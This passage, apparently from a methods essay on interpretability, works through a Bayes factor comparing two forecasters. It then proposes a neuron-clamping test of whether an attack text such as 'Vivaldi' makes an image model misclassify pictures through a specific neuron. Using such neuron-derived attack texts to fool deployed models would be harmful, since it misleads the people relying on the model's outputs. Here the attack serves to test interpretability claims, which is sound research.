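The forecasts also yield a Bayes factor. The forecaster who had access to the neurons gave the four outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.302. The other forecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.101, so the results favour the first by a factor of 3. This calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but they aren't quite, because every text is more likely to work on a class that is easy to attack. A lead on one class could be luck, so the test needs many classes more than many pictures.

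Success in both stages would support the claim about the method, but "Vivaldi" might still work through neurons that the team never looked at. In a final stage, the team would repeat the attack while holding the named neuron at its value for each clean picture, then do the same with other neurons that the word excites about equally. If the success rate fell from 34% to 12% with the named neuron fixed, but only to 31% with the others fixed, the team's account of that neuron would have passed a severe test. If the rate fell only to 31% in both cases, the team would have found an effective attack text but been wrong about why it works.
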